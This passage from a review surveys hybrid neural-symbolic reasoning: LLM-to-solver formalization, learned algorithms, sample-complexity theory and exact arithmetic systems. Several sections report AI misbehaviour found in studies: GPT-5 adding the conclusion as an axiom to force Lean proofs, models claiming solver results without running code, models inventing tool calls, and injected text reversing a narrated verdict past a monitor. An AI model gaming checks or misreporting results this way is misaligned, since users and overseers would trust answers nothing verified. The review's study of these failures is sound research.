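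Whether a wrong formula is too strict or too permissive can matter more than how far it is from the correct one. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a network with a layer that uses the formulas to give zero probability to any output they forbid. On one task, a formula that accepted only 2% of the valid outputs lowered the network's F1 score from 0.81 to 0.70, because training cannot restore an output with zero probability. On another, two models wrote formulas that accepted 1.75 times as many outputs as they should have, but the F1 score fell by at most 0.03 because the network could learn from the data to avoid the extra outputs. A solver that works without training data cannot learn to avoid them, so a missing constraint can be as harmful to it as an extra one.

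### Valid proofs from invented premises

Lean guarantees that a proof follows from its axioms. In everyday reasoning problems, however, the model also writes the axioms, so it could make any proof trivial by adding the conclusion as one. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this behaviour on 303 logic problems that give premises and ask whether a conclusion is true, false or, in some cases, uncertain.

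In the one-pass version, the model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof together and could revise them after compiler errors. Between 87% and 99% of outputs compiled, depending on the model and the instructions. To test for forced proofs, Kim and colleagues ran each problem twice, once with instructions to prove the conclusion true and once to prove it false. If both attempts succeed, either at least one translation is wrong or the premises contradict each other.

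Both attempts succeeded on 7 to 11 of the 203 problems from the FOLIO set. At most four of these remained after Kim and colleagues removed eight problems with contradictory premises or a wrong label. The models usually reported failure when they could not prove the requested answer. A hint that a literal translation might not be enough did not significantly increase the number of problems on which both attempts succeeded.

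Results differed in a two-stage version, where one call wrote the axioms and the theorem and a second had to supply the proof without changing them. GPT-5 still added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analysed, it added the conclusion itself as an axiom. This usually followed failed attempts at a proof. The design may have encouraged it, because the second call could not send a faulty translation back for correction. DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once, but its errors came earlier, in the translation.

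GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated one problem differently. Its premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and its conclusion is that the United States won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise as a statement about a place, could not connect it to the event, and added the conclusion as an axiom, but still answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. The proof was therefore trivial, and the answer, "true", matched the label.

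An ordinary text comparison of the two stages catches GPT-5's addition, but finding DeepSeek-R1's error requires comparing the axioms with the English. Kim and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to make this comparison, and it missed both this error and one in which "a design by Max" had become a design that Max adores. The low rate of forced proofs in the one-pass version therefore counts only the kinds that these checks can detect.

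### Assumptions that the text leaves out

Even a faithful translation may not support the conclusion that a human reader would draw, because people fill gaps with unstated assumptions. Contracts depend heavily on such assumptions. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied clauses from real non-disclosure agreements, each paired with a hypothesis about it. Under strict logic, a clause entails a hypothesis if the clause and the negation of the hypothesis cannot both be true. It contradicts the hypothesis if the clause and the hypothesis itself cannot both be true. Every other pair is neutral.

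When Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by this standard, 89 changed to neutral, 71 of them from entailment, and only 20 changed in any other way. In one example, the clause allows the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The hypothesis is that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. A lawyer would probably accept this, but it follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Without that assumption, a solver correctly returns "neutral" for the formula, even though that answer doesn't help the lawyer.

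Five language models then translated the clauses and hypotheses into logic and wrote code for Z3, a widely used solver. Even judged by the stricter labels, the solver returned "neutral" too often. With DeepSeek-V3.2's translations, 28.9% of all examples were entailments or contradictions classified as neutral, and only 1.9% were neutral examples classified as something else. For another 23.6%, the model produced no usable code, even after three rounds of repair. That share was zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 28.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, so part of the problem is unfamiliarity with the solver's language.

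Telling the models to write down the necessary assumptions did not reliably solve the problem. In one translation of a clause about returning materials, the model added permissions and continuing obligations that the contract did not mention. The standard for acceptable assumptions is also not always clear. Two annotators with the same guidelines agreed on 81% of labels and disagreed mostly about whether a hypothesis was entailed or neutral. Wang and colleagues suggest having the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change a neutral result, and letting a lawyer decide whether to accept them. They did not test this, but it would give the lawyer a specific question instead of an uninformative "neutral".

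### Filters for wrong translations

Some wrong translations give themselves away when they run. Ni and colleagues' system, Draft-and-Prune, exploits this in five steps:

1. The language model drafts a plan in ordinary language, listing the objects in the problem and how each condition should become a constraint.
2. It writes a program from the plan and repairs it up to twice if it does not run.
3. The solver tests every answer option against the program.
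4. The system discards the program unless exactly one option fits.
5. After repeating this for 20 independent plans, it takes a majority vote among the remaining programs.

In the race puzzle, step 4 would remove the translations with two solutions or none. On AR-LSAT with GPT-4, this filter raised accuracy from 45.1% to 78.4%. Without the filter, increasing the number of programs from 10 to 20 raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

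Ni and colleagues also analysed 51 questions that the filtered system got wrong. In 19, no program passed the filter. In 16, every program that passed was wrong, and in the other 16, a wrong answer outvoted a right one. On 32 of the 230 questions, or 14%, the system gave a wrong answer that had passed the filter, an error equivalent to the dropped "not" in the race puzzle.

The filter depends on knowing in advance that exactly one option is correct, which is true of a multiple-choice exam but not of most questions about a contract or a software design. It also uses about 125,000 tokens per question with GPT-4o. AR-LSAT is no longer a hard test. With Gemini 3 Flash, the system scored 95.7%, and Ni and colleagues found faults in nine of the 230 questions, so a perfect system would score about 96% on the original labels.

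*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks the translation itself instead of its consequences. The system analyses each English sentence with a large hand-written grammar, without a language model, and converts the possible readings into logic. A solver then tests whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of them. Having several readings matters because many sentences are ambiguous. "Every student read a book" can mean that each student read some book or that all of them read the same one, and the system accepts a formula for either.

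The system accepts a formula if it matches a reading of the sentence, and rejects it only after checking every reading the grammar allows. If the search is incomplete or the sentence contains a construction the converter can't handle, the system abstains. When Clark and Katz used it to screen translations before passing them to a solver, all the answers it gave were correct. This result excludes the problems on which the system abstained, so it doesn't measure how many problems the system can handle.

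The checks can also guide repairs. The language model corrected 4.8% of faulty translations without feedback from the system, 22.8% with feedback, and 62.6% when it also saw the closest reading from the grammar. In the last case, though, the grammar had already done most of the translation.

The guarantee depends on the grammar and the converter producing only legitimate readings, and even a legitimate reading may not be the one the author intended. Three of the four test sets use the simple sentences typical of artificial logic problems, which are much easier to analyse than a contract. Checking sentences one by one also does not address missing assumptions, so even a perfect translation of the clause about confidential information would be labelled neutral.

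### From the solver's result to the reported answer

A language model often turns a solver's result into an answer for the user, a step that Huang and Deng (2026) call narration in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*. Many solvers provide a certificate, a record that a separate program can use to confirm the result. The certificate covers the formula and the solver's verdict on it, but not the answer the model writes afterwards.

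Narration can go wrong even with a one-word verdict. To prove that a program never crashes, a system asks the solver for a case in which it crashes. "Unsatisfiable" means that no such case exists, so the system should tell the user that the program is safe. Huang and Deng show that misleading text in the model's input can lead it to repeat the verdict correctly but draw the opposite conclusion.

A monitor that only checks that the model repeated the verdict correctly would miss such a reversal. Huang and Deng prove that a monitor can catch every reversed conclusion only if it can compute the right conclusion from the verdict. A program that can do this might as well show the user that conclusion instead of the model's version. The user then gets the right answer to a yes-or-no question, provided that the formula was right. This doesn't help with explanations, which still need the model's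 own words.

The reported result can differ from the real one even without an attacker. In their contract study, Wang and colleagues also prompted each model to classify the examples by running the solver on its own formal translation. The models produced classifications without executing the code, and often reported an entailment or a contradiction where a real run gave "neutral". Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering. Its rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding invalid code lowered Qwen's rate to 28.6%.

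The invented results were often better answers than the real solver's. By the relabelled standard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 83.0% of the time on its own and 74.5% with the solver. For Qwen, the figures were 69.1% and 48.3%, although invalid code explains part of that gap. A comparison based only on accuracy would therefore favour the models' informal judgement, but a user who believes a solver has confirmed the answer would be mistaken.

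Models may also invent the tool. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked models questions that require a tool, such as the current time in a particular village, without providing one. Another language model judged whether each response made up a tool or its output. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 34.8% of responses. The rate rose to 90.2% after reinforcement learning on tool use with written reasoning, and to 41.4% after the same training without the reasoning. Rates for the newer Qwen3 models were between 4% and 9%.

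The controlling programs described earlier can't stop a model from writing as though it had made a call when it hadn't. A separate display of the executor's log would let the user see whether anything ran.

### Correct results in place of an argument

A system can choose the right operation, copy the numbers correctly and report the result accurately, but still conclude more than the result supports. In terms of Mohsenvand's bound, this is an error of combination. For example, a program that evaluates *n*² + *n* + 41 for every *n* from 0 to 39 gets a prime each time. These results don't show that the formula always gives a prime, and for *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

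*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) describes a related habit called tool-induced myopia, in which a model with access to code narrows its reasoning to what the code can compute. For example, the model may search numerically for a minimum instead of proving that no smaller value exists. The final answer may still be right. Using code for a calculation within a complete argument does not count as tool-induced myopia.

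They collected competition problems for which a language model judged Python useful but not sufficient, and set 1,000 of them to seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with and without a code interpreter. They then assessed the reasoning in solutions with correct final answers in three ways. GPT-5 compared the two versions' solutions and chose the one with fewer errors. The miss rate measured how many steps of a written reference solution were absent from the model's solution. Finally, a small model trained on about 800,000 labelled steps rated each step. The averages over the seven models were:

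| Measure | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Solutions the judge preferred | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Reference steps missing | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| Step rating | 76.7% | 71.1% |

All three measures of reasoning got worse while accuracy improved. The gap also widened for most models as they made more calls, but harder problems probably lead to more calls, so difficulty could explain some of the widening.

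Most of the gain in accuracy came from o4-mini, which rose from 45.1% to 64.4%, and Claude Opus 4, which rose from 28.0% to 40.5%. The other five models gained 1.3 points on average. These two were also the only models for which the judge preferred the solutions with code, by 50.9% to 49.0% for o4-mini and 58.6% to 41.3% for Claude Opus 4. By this measure, the models that benefited most from the tool did not reason worse with it.

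The other two measures also have problems. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that the miss rate may penalise correct solutions that take a different route from the reference. Even without code, the models' correct solutions lacked almost half of the reference steps. Code can also legitimately replace steps that the reference works out by hand, so an increase of 2.6 points is weak evidence of worse reasoning. If each version is scored on all the problems it answered correctly, the version with code may also be scored on harder problems.

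The step ratings are hard to interpret because they rank the models in an implausible order. Without code, GPT-4.1-mini received 93.0% and GPT-5 57.5%, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues note that such raters do poorly on long, complex reasoning, and they use the ratings mainly to compare two versions of the same model, where this bias should matter less. But a rater trained on ordinary written steps may also undervalue steps that rely on code.

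The judge's comparisons are better evidence, because the judge compared two solutions by the same model, shown in random order. For GPT-5, it preferred the version without code in 56.0% of cases, which is unlikely to be chance given several hundred comparisons. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figure was 52.7%, which is within the sampling error because there were no more than about 250 correct solutions to compare. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also read solutions that their measures had flagged as high-risk and found tool-induced myopia in about 55% of them.

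The results support the claim that some models with code sometimes leave out parts of a proof and still get the right answer. They do not show that access to code generally makes reasoning worse, and newer models may behave differently. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also trained a model to treat code output as supporting evidence for its argument. Its accuracy was 0.6 points higher than that of the untrained version with code and 3.0 points higher than that of the version without code.

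## Learning the operations inside the network instead

Errors at the interface arise because a network has to turn what it has read into symbols before an executor can use it. End-to-end learning removes that step, so the network doesn't have to convert its vectors into digits, formulas or code. The main argument for this approach is that converting vectors into symbols loses information that even an exact executor can't restore. The main arguments against it are that learning an operation takes data and that it is hard to be sure the network has learned it.

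### The bottleneck argument

Veličković and Blundell (2021), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, trace the problem back to a 1955 study of railways by Harris and Ross. To find the tracks that limited a network's traffic, Harris and Ross described each track by a single number, its capacity. This gave them a mathematical problem, for which researchers later found efficient algorithms. But Harris and Ross admitted that estimating the capacities was largely a matter of judgement and experience. If the estimates are bad, even an exact algorithm can give the wrong answer for the real railway.

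A hybrid has the same weakness when a network supplies the estimates. Suppose a network predicts the travel time on each road, and Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, picks the route. One route crosses a drawbridge and takes 10 minutes, or 30 if the bridge is up, which happens one time in five. Its average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 minutes. Another route always takes 15. The algorithm picks the bridge, even for a driver whose train leaves in 20 minutes, because a single estimate per road leaves out how much the travel time varies.

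Veličković and Blundell call this the algorithmic bottleneck. They propose replacing the algorithm with a network that imitates it but works on long vectors. A vector can hold the average, the spread and other information, and if one of its entries is badly wrong, the others can compensate. They expect this to help most when there is too little training data for accurate estimates.

A programmer could also keep the exact algorithm and pass it probabilities, as DeepProbLog does with digits. In the drawbridge example, the code would choose the route most likely to allow an on-time arrival. But the programmer has to know in advance which information matters, and calculating with probabilities can be slow. The bottleneck argument is therefore strongest for messy quantities such as traffic. It is weak for clearly written digits, because once the network has recognised a 7, the sum needs nothing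 else from the picture.

### Encoder, processor and decoder

The method, called neural algorithmic reasoning, has three stages:

1. Ordinary code runs the classical algorithm *A* on artificial inputs, which provides as many training examples as anyone wants.
2. Three networks learn together to imitate the algorithm. The encoder *f* turns an input into vectors, the processor *P* transforms the vectors step by step, and the decoder *g* turns the result into an output, so that *g*(*P*(*f*(*x*))) ≈ *A*(*x*).
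3. The designers freeze the processor's weights and replace the encoder and decoder with new ones for raw data, such as live traffic readings. Training on real examples adjusts only these new parts, using gradients that pass through the processor.

The processor is often a graph neural network, which keeps a vector for each point in a network of connections and updates it using the vectors of neighbouring points. This resembles how many classical algorithms work. Bellman-Ford, for example, finds shortest distances by repeatedly applying one rule:

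*d*(*v*) ← min(*d*(*v*), *d*(*u*) + *w*(*u*, *v*)),

where *d* is the shortest distance found so far and *w*(*u*, *v*) is the length of the road from *u* to *v*.

The design still requires someone to know which algorithm to imitate. It also loses the algorithm's guarantee of correctness because, as Veličković and Blundell acknowledge, networks cannot guarantee correct results for every input, even in a task as simple as sorting.

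In *Reasoning-Modulated Representations* (2021), Veličković, Bošnjak and colleagues tested the method on videos of ten bouncing balls. They trained a processor on the balls' coordinates from a physics simulator, then used it to predict the next video frame. The average squared error per pixel was 7.94 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 9.47 × 10⁻⁴ for the same network trained entirely on video. In a second test, the processor learned how the 128 bytes of memory in an Atari games console change during play. A network that used this processor learned significantly better representations of the screen in 15 of 24 games and significantly worse ones in one game. A processor trained on one game often helped with another.

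Both comparisons show that a network benefits from learning a known algorithm first. Neither includes an exact executor, so they don't show whether imitating the algorithm works better than running it.

The same researchers looked for the bottleneck by shortening the vectors. In the Atari test, accuracy generally fell as they cut the length from 64 numbers to 2. The bouncing-ball network normally used 128 numbers for each ball. With 32 or fewer, its error on new videos rose sharply while its training error kept falling. When they forced the information through the balls' coordinates alone, the error was 341.4 × 10⁻⁴, about 43 times as high as with the full vectors.

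The bottleneck argument predicts this, but overfitting could also explain it. A network overfits when it fits peculiarities of its training examples, and the usual sign is that training error falls while error on new data rises. Even the version restricted to coordinates used a learned processor, not the simulator. A direct test of the hybrid would pass the encoder's coordinates to the simulator itself.

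### Where learned algorithms go wrong

An ordinary program can compare 0.512 with 0.514 as easily as 1 with 100. Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković (2023) found in *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* that a simplified network trained on Bellman-Ford often chose wrongly between paths of similar length. In nearly all of its mistakes, the network had found the right answer at an earlier step and then replaced it, which the real algorithm never does. They suspect that this difficulty separating close values comes from a step that keeps only the largest of several incoming values. The gradient then reaches only that value, so training gives no signal that a slightly smaller one would have been better.

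The network was also less accurate on values outside its training range. It had been trained on road maps with mostly short distances. When Mirjanić and colleagues halved the chance that any two points were connected, paths became longer and accuracy fell from 93% to 87%. Scaling down all the road lengths restored accuracy. Whenever the network predicted a distance above 1.5, its answer was wrong.

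They proposed two remedies: replacing the largest value with a weighted average that favours large values, and shrinking all vectors slightly at every step. They tested these on CLRS-30, a benchmark of 30 textbook algorithms, using a stronger network called Triplet-GMPNN. The original version came first on 11 algorithms, and one or another of three modified versions came first on the other 19. This does not show that the remedies helped, because the original would come first on only seven or eight if all four versions were equally good. The weighted average alone beat the original on half of the algorithms. The stronger network also handled long distances well without either remedy, so this failure is not inherent in learned processors.

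Some algorithms seem much harder to learn than others. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) trained graph networks at least 128 times per algorithm and tested them on inputs larger than those used in training. Breadth-first search, which explores all neighbouring points before moving further away, averaged 94.8%. Depth-first search, which follows one path at a time, averaged 11.8%, although it reached about 99% on inputs of the training sizes. The gap remained when they made breadth-first search visit one neighbour at a time and simplified the training data for depth-first search. They say this is because training finds algorithms with many parallel steps more easily than ones that must run in sequence.

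They also calculated weights that make a slightly modified network carry out Bellman-Ford exactly. A suitable network can therefore represent the exact algorithm, even though training on examples reached only 86.6%. The calculated version stores each distance as a single number, the kind of narrow representation that, according to the bottleneck argument, should be avoided.

More recent results weaken the case against learning sequential algorithms. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction*, gave Triplet-GMPNN a better encoder and also trained it to reconstruct the encoder's input from the encoder's vectors. Accuracy on depth-first search rose from around 60% to nearly 100%. Average accuracy across all 30 algorithms rose from 83.6% to 87.1%, and to 88.4% when the system also had to fill in hidden parts of the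 input. The last figure is slightly inflated because it uses the best of five settings. Accuracy on search tasks, such as finding an item in a sorted list, stayed at about 61%. The test inputs had up to 64 elements, and the original algorithms make no mistakes at that size.

### How many examples each approach needs

An executor needs no training data to perform its operation. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) argued in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* that dividing a system into meaningful parts can exponentially reduce the training data it needs. Both worked at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, and were concerned with systems that must almost never fail. To confirm that an end-to-end system fails at most once in a billion cases, testers need on the order of a billion examples, because a much smaller sample would probably contain no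 failures even if the true rate were twice as high.

Now suppose that three detectors look for vehicles, and the system fails only if all three miss one. If their failures are nearly independent,

P(failure) ≤ *c*³ × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃,

where *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the detectors' failure rates and *c* is 1 for complete independence and slightly more otherwise. By their formula, about 16,400 tests without a miss by any detector show with 95% confidence that each rate is below one in 1,000. With *c* = 1, the combined rate is then below one in a billion. With *T* detectors, the number of tests grows roughly as (1/ε)^(1/*T*) instead of 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable failure rate.

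The result depends on two assumptions that the tests cannot confirm. The first is that the three detectors rarely all fail together, but fog might blind several at once, and 16,400 tests are far too few to measure how often all three fail. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also assume that the whole system almost never fails while its parts are working, but checking this would take as many examples as checking an end-to-end system.

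A network that reads digits and passes them to a calculator doesn't have redundant parts like these, because a single misread digit makes the sum wrong. The exponential saving therefore supports using redundant parts, but it doesn't extend to every system that separates reading from calculation.

In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) studied how hard it is to learn a long calculation from its final answer. In their model, the same unknown rule runs *T* times, each time reading all the symbols so far and adding one more, and the last symbol is the answer. The learner must search a class of rules that includes the true one for a rule that fits the training data. The class's VC dimension, *D*, measures its flexibility as the largest number of inputs for which its rules can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no outputs.

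The number of examples a learner needs can grow in proportion to *T* × *D* if it is trained only on final answers. Training on every step reduces this growth to at most *D* × log *T*, apart from factors for the required accuracy. For *D* = 10 and *T* = 1,000, Joshi and colleagues can construct a class for which training on fewer than 5,000 final answers has at least an 80% chance of leaving an error rate of 25% or more. With every step visible, the corresponding quantity, *D* × ln *T*, is about 69.

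This is a worst case, and it assumes error-free data and a rule that never changes. The gap also disappears if the class contains a finite number of rules, *N*. Then

(2/ε) × (ln *N* + ln(1/δ))

examples are enough with or without the steps, for an error rate of at most ε with probability 1 − δ. Any network stored on a computer has finitely many possible settings, so the growth with *T* must eventually stop. The limit can be enormous, however, because ln *N* is about 111 million for a network with ten million 16-bit weights. Finding a rule that fits only the answers can also take impractically long, even when it is easy to find one that fits the steps. A calculator is the opposite extreme, since its operation is already fixed, *N* is 1 and ln *N* is 0. LaSynth's learned executor, by contrast, had to learn from final outputs.

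A learner can reduce the number of labels it needs by choosing what to study. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the learner divides a long calculation into shorter ones, learns those and combines them. Labelling every step of one calculation with *T* steps takes *T* labels. If the learner can ask for the state at any step it chooses, the total number of labels it needs grows more slowly than any fixed power of *T*.

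The new method gives a similar improvement for reinforcement learning. Suppose a model gets a ten-step block right half the time. It would complete 100 such blocks in a row with probability 0.5¹⁰⁰, about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so it would practically never receive a reward for a correct final answer. With the new method, the starting model only needs a reasonable chance of solving short blocks. The theory assumes that each step has a single correct result and that the current state contains everything the next step needs. Ordinary language models don't fit the second assumption well, because they read the whole history.

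Decomposition can also make learning harder. In a constructed example, 1,000 unfamiliar signs each have an arbitrary name, and a table gives "yes" or "no" for each name. The "yes" signs all happen to be red, and the others are blue. A hybrid must learn to name the signs before it can use the table. Knowing one sign's name doesn't help predict another's, so the hybrid needs labelled images of about 900 signs to name 90% of them. An end-to-end learner that considers only the four possible rules based on colour needs at most 88 examples to reach 90% accuracy with 95% probability, by the sample-size formula for finite hypothesis classes.

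End-to-end learning works better here because the answer depends on much less information than the signs' names do. The example assumes that the learner uses colour and that the pattern continues to hold. If somebody later added a blue sign that meant "yes", the end-to-end system would get it wrong, while the hybrid would need only the sign's name and a new row in the table.

*Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) showed that training several modules together can fail even on a trivial task. Each module had to copy a number from 1 to 10 through a layer of four units. Each added module made training take roughly ten times as long, and with five modules, eight of ten runs had not succeeded after a billion gradient calculations. A digit reader that reached about 99.3% accuracy on its own learned nothing when trained with four such modules on top of it. The modules lacked the shortcut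 connections that many modern networks use to carry gradients past several layers. A single module could also have done the whole chain's job, so the difficulty came from the imposed structure, not the task.

### Long arithmetic without a calculator

Language models are the strongest current evidence that networks can learn exact operations well enough for practical use. In his test of 220 long sums and products, Mohsenvand allowed up to 32,768 tokens for each answer from the models that reasoned first, and his account mentions no tools. The table breaks down some of the scores by length. Its last two rows show Sketchpad, his own system, and the small model he built it from:

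| System | Sums of 10–100 digits (60) | Sums of 300 digits (20) | Sums of 1,000 digits (20) | Products of 2–20 digits (120) | Total (220) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 120 | 199 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 149 |
| Sketchpad | 60 | 20 | 20 | 120 | 220 |
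| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 23 |

Many of the failures came from running out of tokens rather than from arithmetic errors. Gemini ran out on 9 of the 13 problems it missed, and DeepSeek on 17 of its 18 failures with 1,000-digit sums. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude always finished within the limit, and their wrong answers differed from the correct ones in 1 to 637 digits. Each model had one attempt per problem, so the difference between 217 and 216 is not meaningful.

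These models are very accurate. GPT-6.1 Sol made three errors in 40 sums with 26,000 columns in total, so it may have made only about one slip per 9,000 columns. But the validation problem from autonomous driving applies here too. A model that gets 120 out of 120 products right could still have a failure rate of up to about 2.5%, at 95% confidence. Sketchpad's perfect score would have the same limitation if it were the only evidence.

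### How Sketchpad guarantees its answers

Sketchpad teaches a small network the individual steps of schoolbook arithmetic and leaves the order of the steps to ordinary code. The network is Qwen3.5-0.8B, which reads images as well as text, with about ten million added weights. The code, called the runtime, lays out the problem as an image of a grid with one digit in each cell. To add 58 and 67, the system works as follows:

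1. The runtime shows the network the three cells of the right-hand column: a blank for the carry, 8 and 7.
2. The network outputs 15. The runtime writes the 5 below and puts the 1 at the top of the next column.
3. The network sees 1, 5 and 6 and outputs 12. The runtime writes the 2 and carries the 1.
4. The network sees 1 and two blanks and outputs 1, which completes the answer, 125.
5. The network sees three blanks and outputs a signal to stop.

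At each step, the network receives only the name of the operation and the three cells, which Mohsenvand calls a view. It has no access to the rest of the grid or any earlier output, so every case can be listed. For addition, the carry cell is blank or 1, and the other two cells each hold a digit or a blank, so there are 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 views. Like the 200-entry table for column addition, these views cover numbers of any length. Multiplication needs another 1,553 views, and subtraction and division bring the total to 2,446.

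Mohsenvand trained and then tested the network on all of these views, so no unseen cases remain. Without the added weights, the network had passed only 12 of the views.

A theorem, proved by induction, extends this result to numbers of any length. The network's calculation starts with the same grid as a perfect one. If the two grids match at some step, the network receives a view from the list and gives the correct output, so the grids also match at the next step, and therefore at every step until the end. Conversely, if the network gives the wrong output for a view that some problem reaches, its calculation for that problem differs from the perfect one.

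The proof assumes that the runtime follows the right procedure and shows only views from the list. Mohsenvand checked the theorem in Lean but did not formally prove that his runtime meets these conditions. Instead, the runtime checks at every step that the view is on the list. The composition bound for systems that make several exact calls builds on the same theorem.

The guarantee must also hold despite small numerical differences between computers. A network gives every possible output a score and chooses the highest. On the laptop that ran the system, the correct output led the next best by at least 3.02 on every view, so no change of less than 1.51 in the individual scores could alter a result. Processing several views together changed the scores by at most 1.09 in the combinations Mohsenvand tried. More drastic changes can cause errors, and storing the weights of an earlier version in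 only four bits each turned some leads of 9.4 into deficits of 8.9. On a new graphics processor, the software by default rechecks only the tenth of the views with the smallest leads, but the full guarantee requires testing every view.

Sketchpad is too slow to be a practical replacement for a calculator. A step takes about a tenth of a second, and multiplying two six-digit numbers takes about 6.5 seconds. It is useful because it shows that an ordinary pretrained network can come with a guarantee of exact results if someone writes the code around it.

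### Why earlier steps must not stay in context

A language model that reasons in text reads its own earlier steps, so its input keeps growing and no finite list covers every case. Mohsenvand proves that no finite set of tests is enough for such systems by constructing, for any set, a network that passes all the tests but fails on a longer calculation.

The construction uses a task with two states, *u* and *v*, where the correct rule is to keep the current state. Starting from *u*, the answer is therefore always *u*. The network gives the current state a score of *R*, but it also has a faulty component that reads the whole context and adds

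4*Rk* / (*B* + *n*)

to the score of *v*. Here *n* is the number of tokens after the first, *k* is the number of those that mark a step, and *B* is a large constant. In a short context, *B* keeps the addition small. As the context grows, *k* approaches half of *n*, so the addition approaches 2*R* and eventually exceeds *R*. The network then switches to *v* and stays there.

If the longest test has 100 tokens, Mohsenvand sets *B* to 305. The network passes every test and gives the correct state until step 152, where it fails. Longer tests would reveal the fault, but a network with the same fault and a larger *B* would pass them too. If the runtime removed the earlier steps each time, the addition would never grow and the same network would always be correct.

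GPT-6.1 Sol may not contain such a fault, and a model with a long context may be exact, but tests alone cannot prove that it is. A proof about the weights could establish this, for example by showing that earlier text never changes any score by more than half the correct answer's lead.

### Whether tool use vindicates hybrids

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus holds that language models that call tools vindicate hybrids of neural networks and symbolic systems. On this view, developers added code interpreters because networks could not reliably perform exact symbolic operations themselves. Connectionists, who think intelligence can arise in learned networks without built-in symbols, reply that symbols are tools a learned system can use. A person can use a calculator without having a brain that works like one, and a model that writes Python has learned from data when to write it and what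 to write.

Tool-using models do not settle the debate, because both sides can describe the same system accurately. They disagree about whether its ability comes mainly from the network or the tool. One way to test this is to remove the tool and measure how much ability remains. In October 2026, the best models kept nearly all of their ability at long arithmetic without the tool, so the main reason to use an external executor for that task is that it guarantees exact results.

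A defender of hybrids could answer that a model that adds 1,000-digit numbers in text is manipulating symbols according to rules. That is true, but the model learned those rules, whereas people wrote the rules a calculator follows. Yann LeCun, for instance, objects specifically to built-in mechanisms for symbols. A successful network can be symbolic if the word describes what a system does, but it is evidence for the connectionists if the word describes how people built the system.

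Sketchpad falls between the two approaches. The digit rules are in the network's weights, and Mohsenvand changed the network's output to a chosen digit in 159 of 160 trials by altering its internal vectors after layer 20 of 24. But he supplied the correct output for every view, and ordinary code stores the digits and moves from one column to the next.

The strongest evidence for Marcus's position would be an important task that networks cannot learn without hand-written symbolic parts, however much data and text they use. Long multiplication no longer looks like a good candidate. But connectionists have yet to produce a large language model that, like a calculator, guarantees correct results without outside code. Sketchpad has this guarantee, but only because its hand-written runtime limits the network's input.

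## Measured comparisons of hybrids and end-to-end systems

When a model writes Python instead of reasoning in text, both the form of the solution and the means of executing it change. If the model scores higher with Python, the gain may come from exact execution, or writing code may have led the model to a better plan. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by adding a condition in which the model writes a program and works out its output without running it.

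### Text, simulated code and executed code

Each model attempted the same problems in three ways:

1. Text reasoning: the model explains its solution in ordinary language, without code, and gives an answer.
2. Simulated code: the model writes a Python program, works through it in text as an interpreter would, and gives an answer.
3. Executed code: a real Python interpreter runs the program that the model wrote for the simulation.

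Text reasoning and simulated code express the solution in different forms, but in both the model works out the answer itself. Simulated and executed code use the same program, so any difference in accuracy between them comes from the execution.

Six models attempted each of 1,113 problems three times in every condition. The problems came from 40 tasks, ranging from arithmetic to route planning. Accuracy was 17.21% for text reasoning, 17.37% for simulated code and 48.84% for executed code. Writing code made no measurable difference to accuracy on average (95% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.61 points), but executing it raised accuracy by 31.47 points (29.20 to 33.71).

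Because the simulation and the interpreter shared a program, this gain splits exactly into two parts:

gain = P(execution right, simulation wrong) − P(execution wrong, simulation right) = 33.08% − 1.61%.

The 1.61% covers cases where the model got the right answer although its program failed, either because it detected the fault or ignored the program. The same figures imply that the model correctly simulated only about a third of the correct programs. Executing a wrong program helped little, and 70% of the failed programs ran normally and returned a wrong answer.

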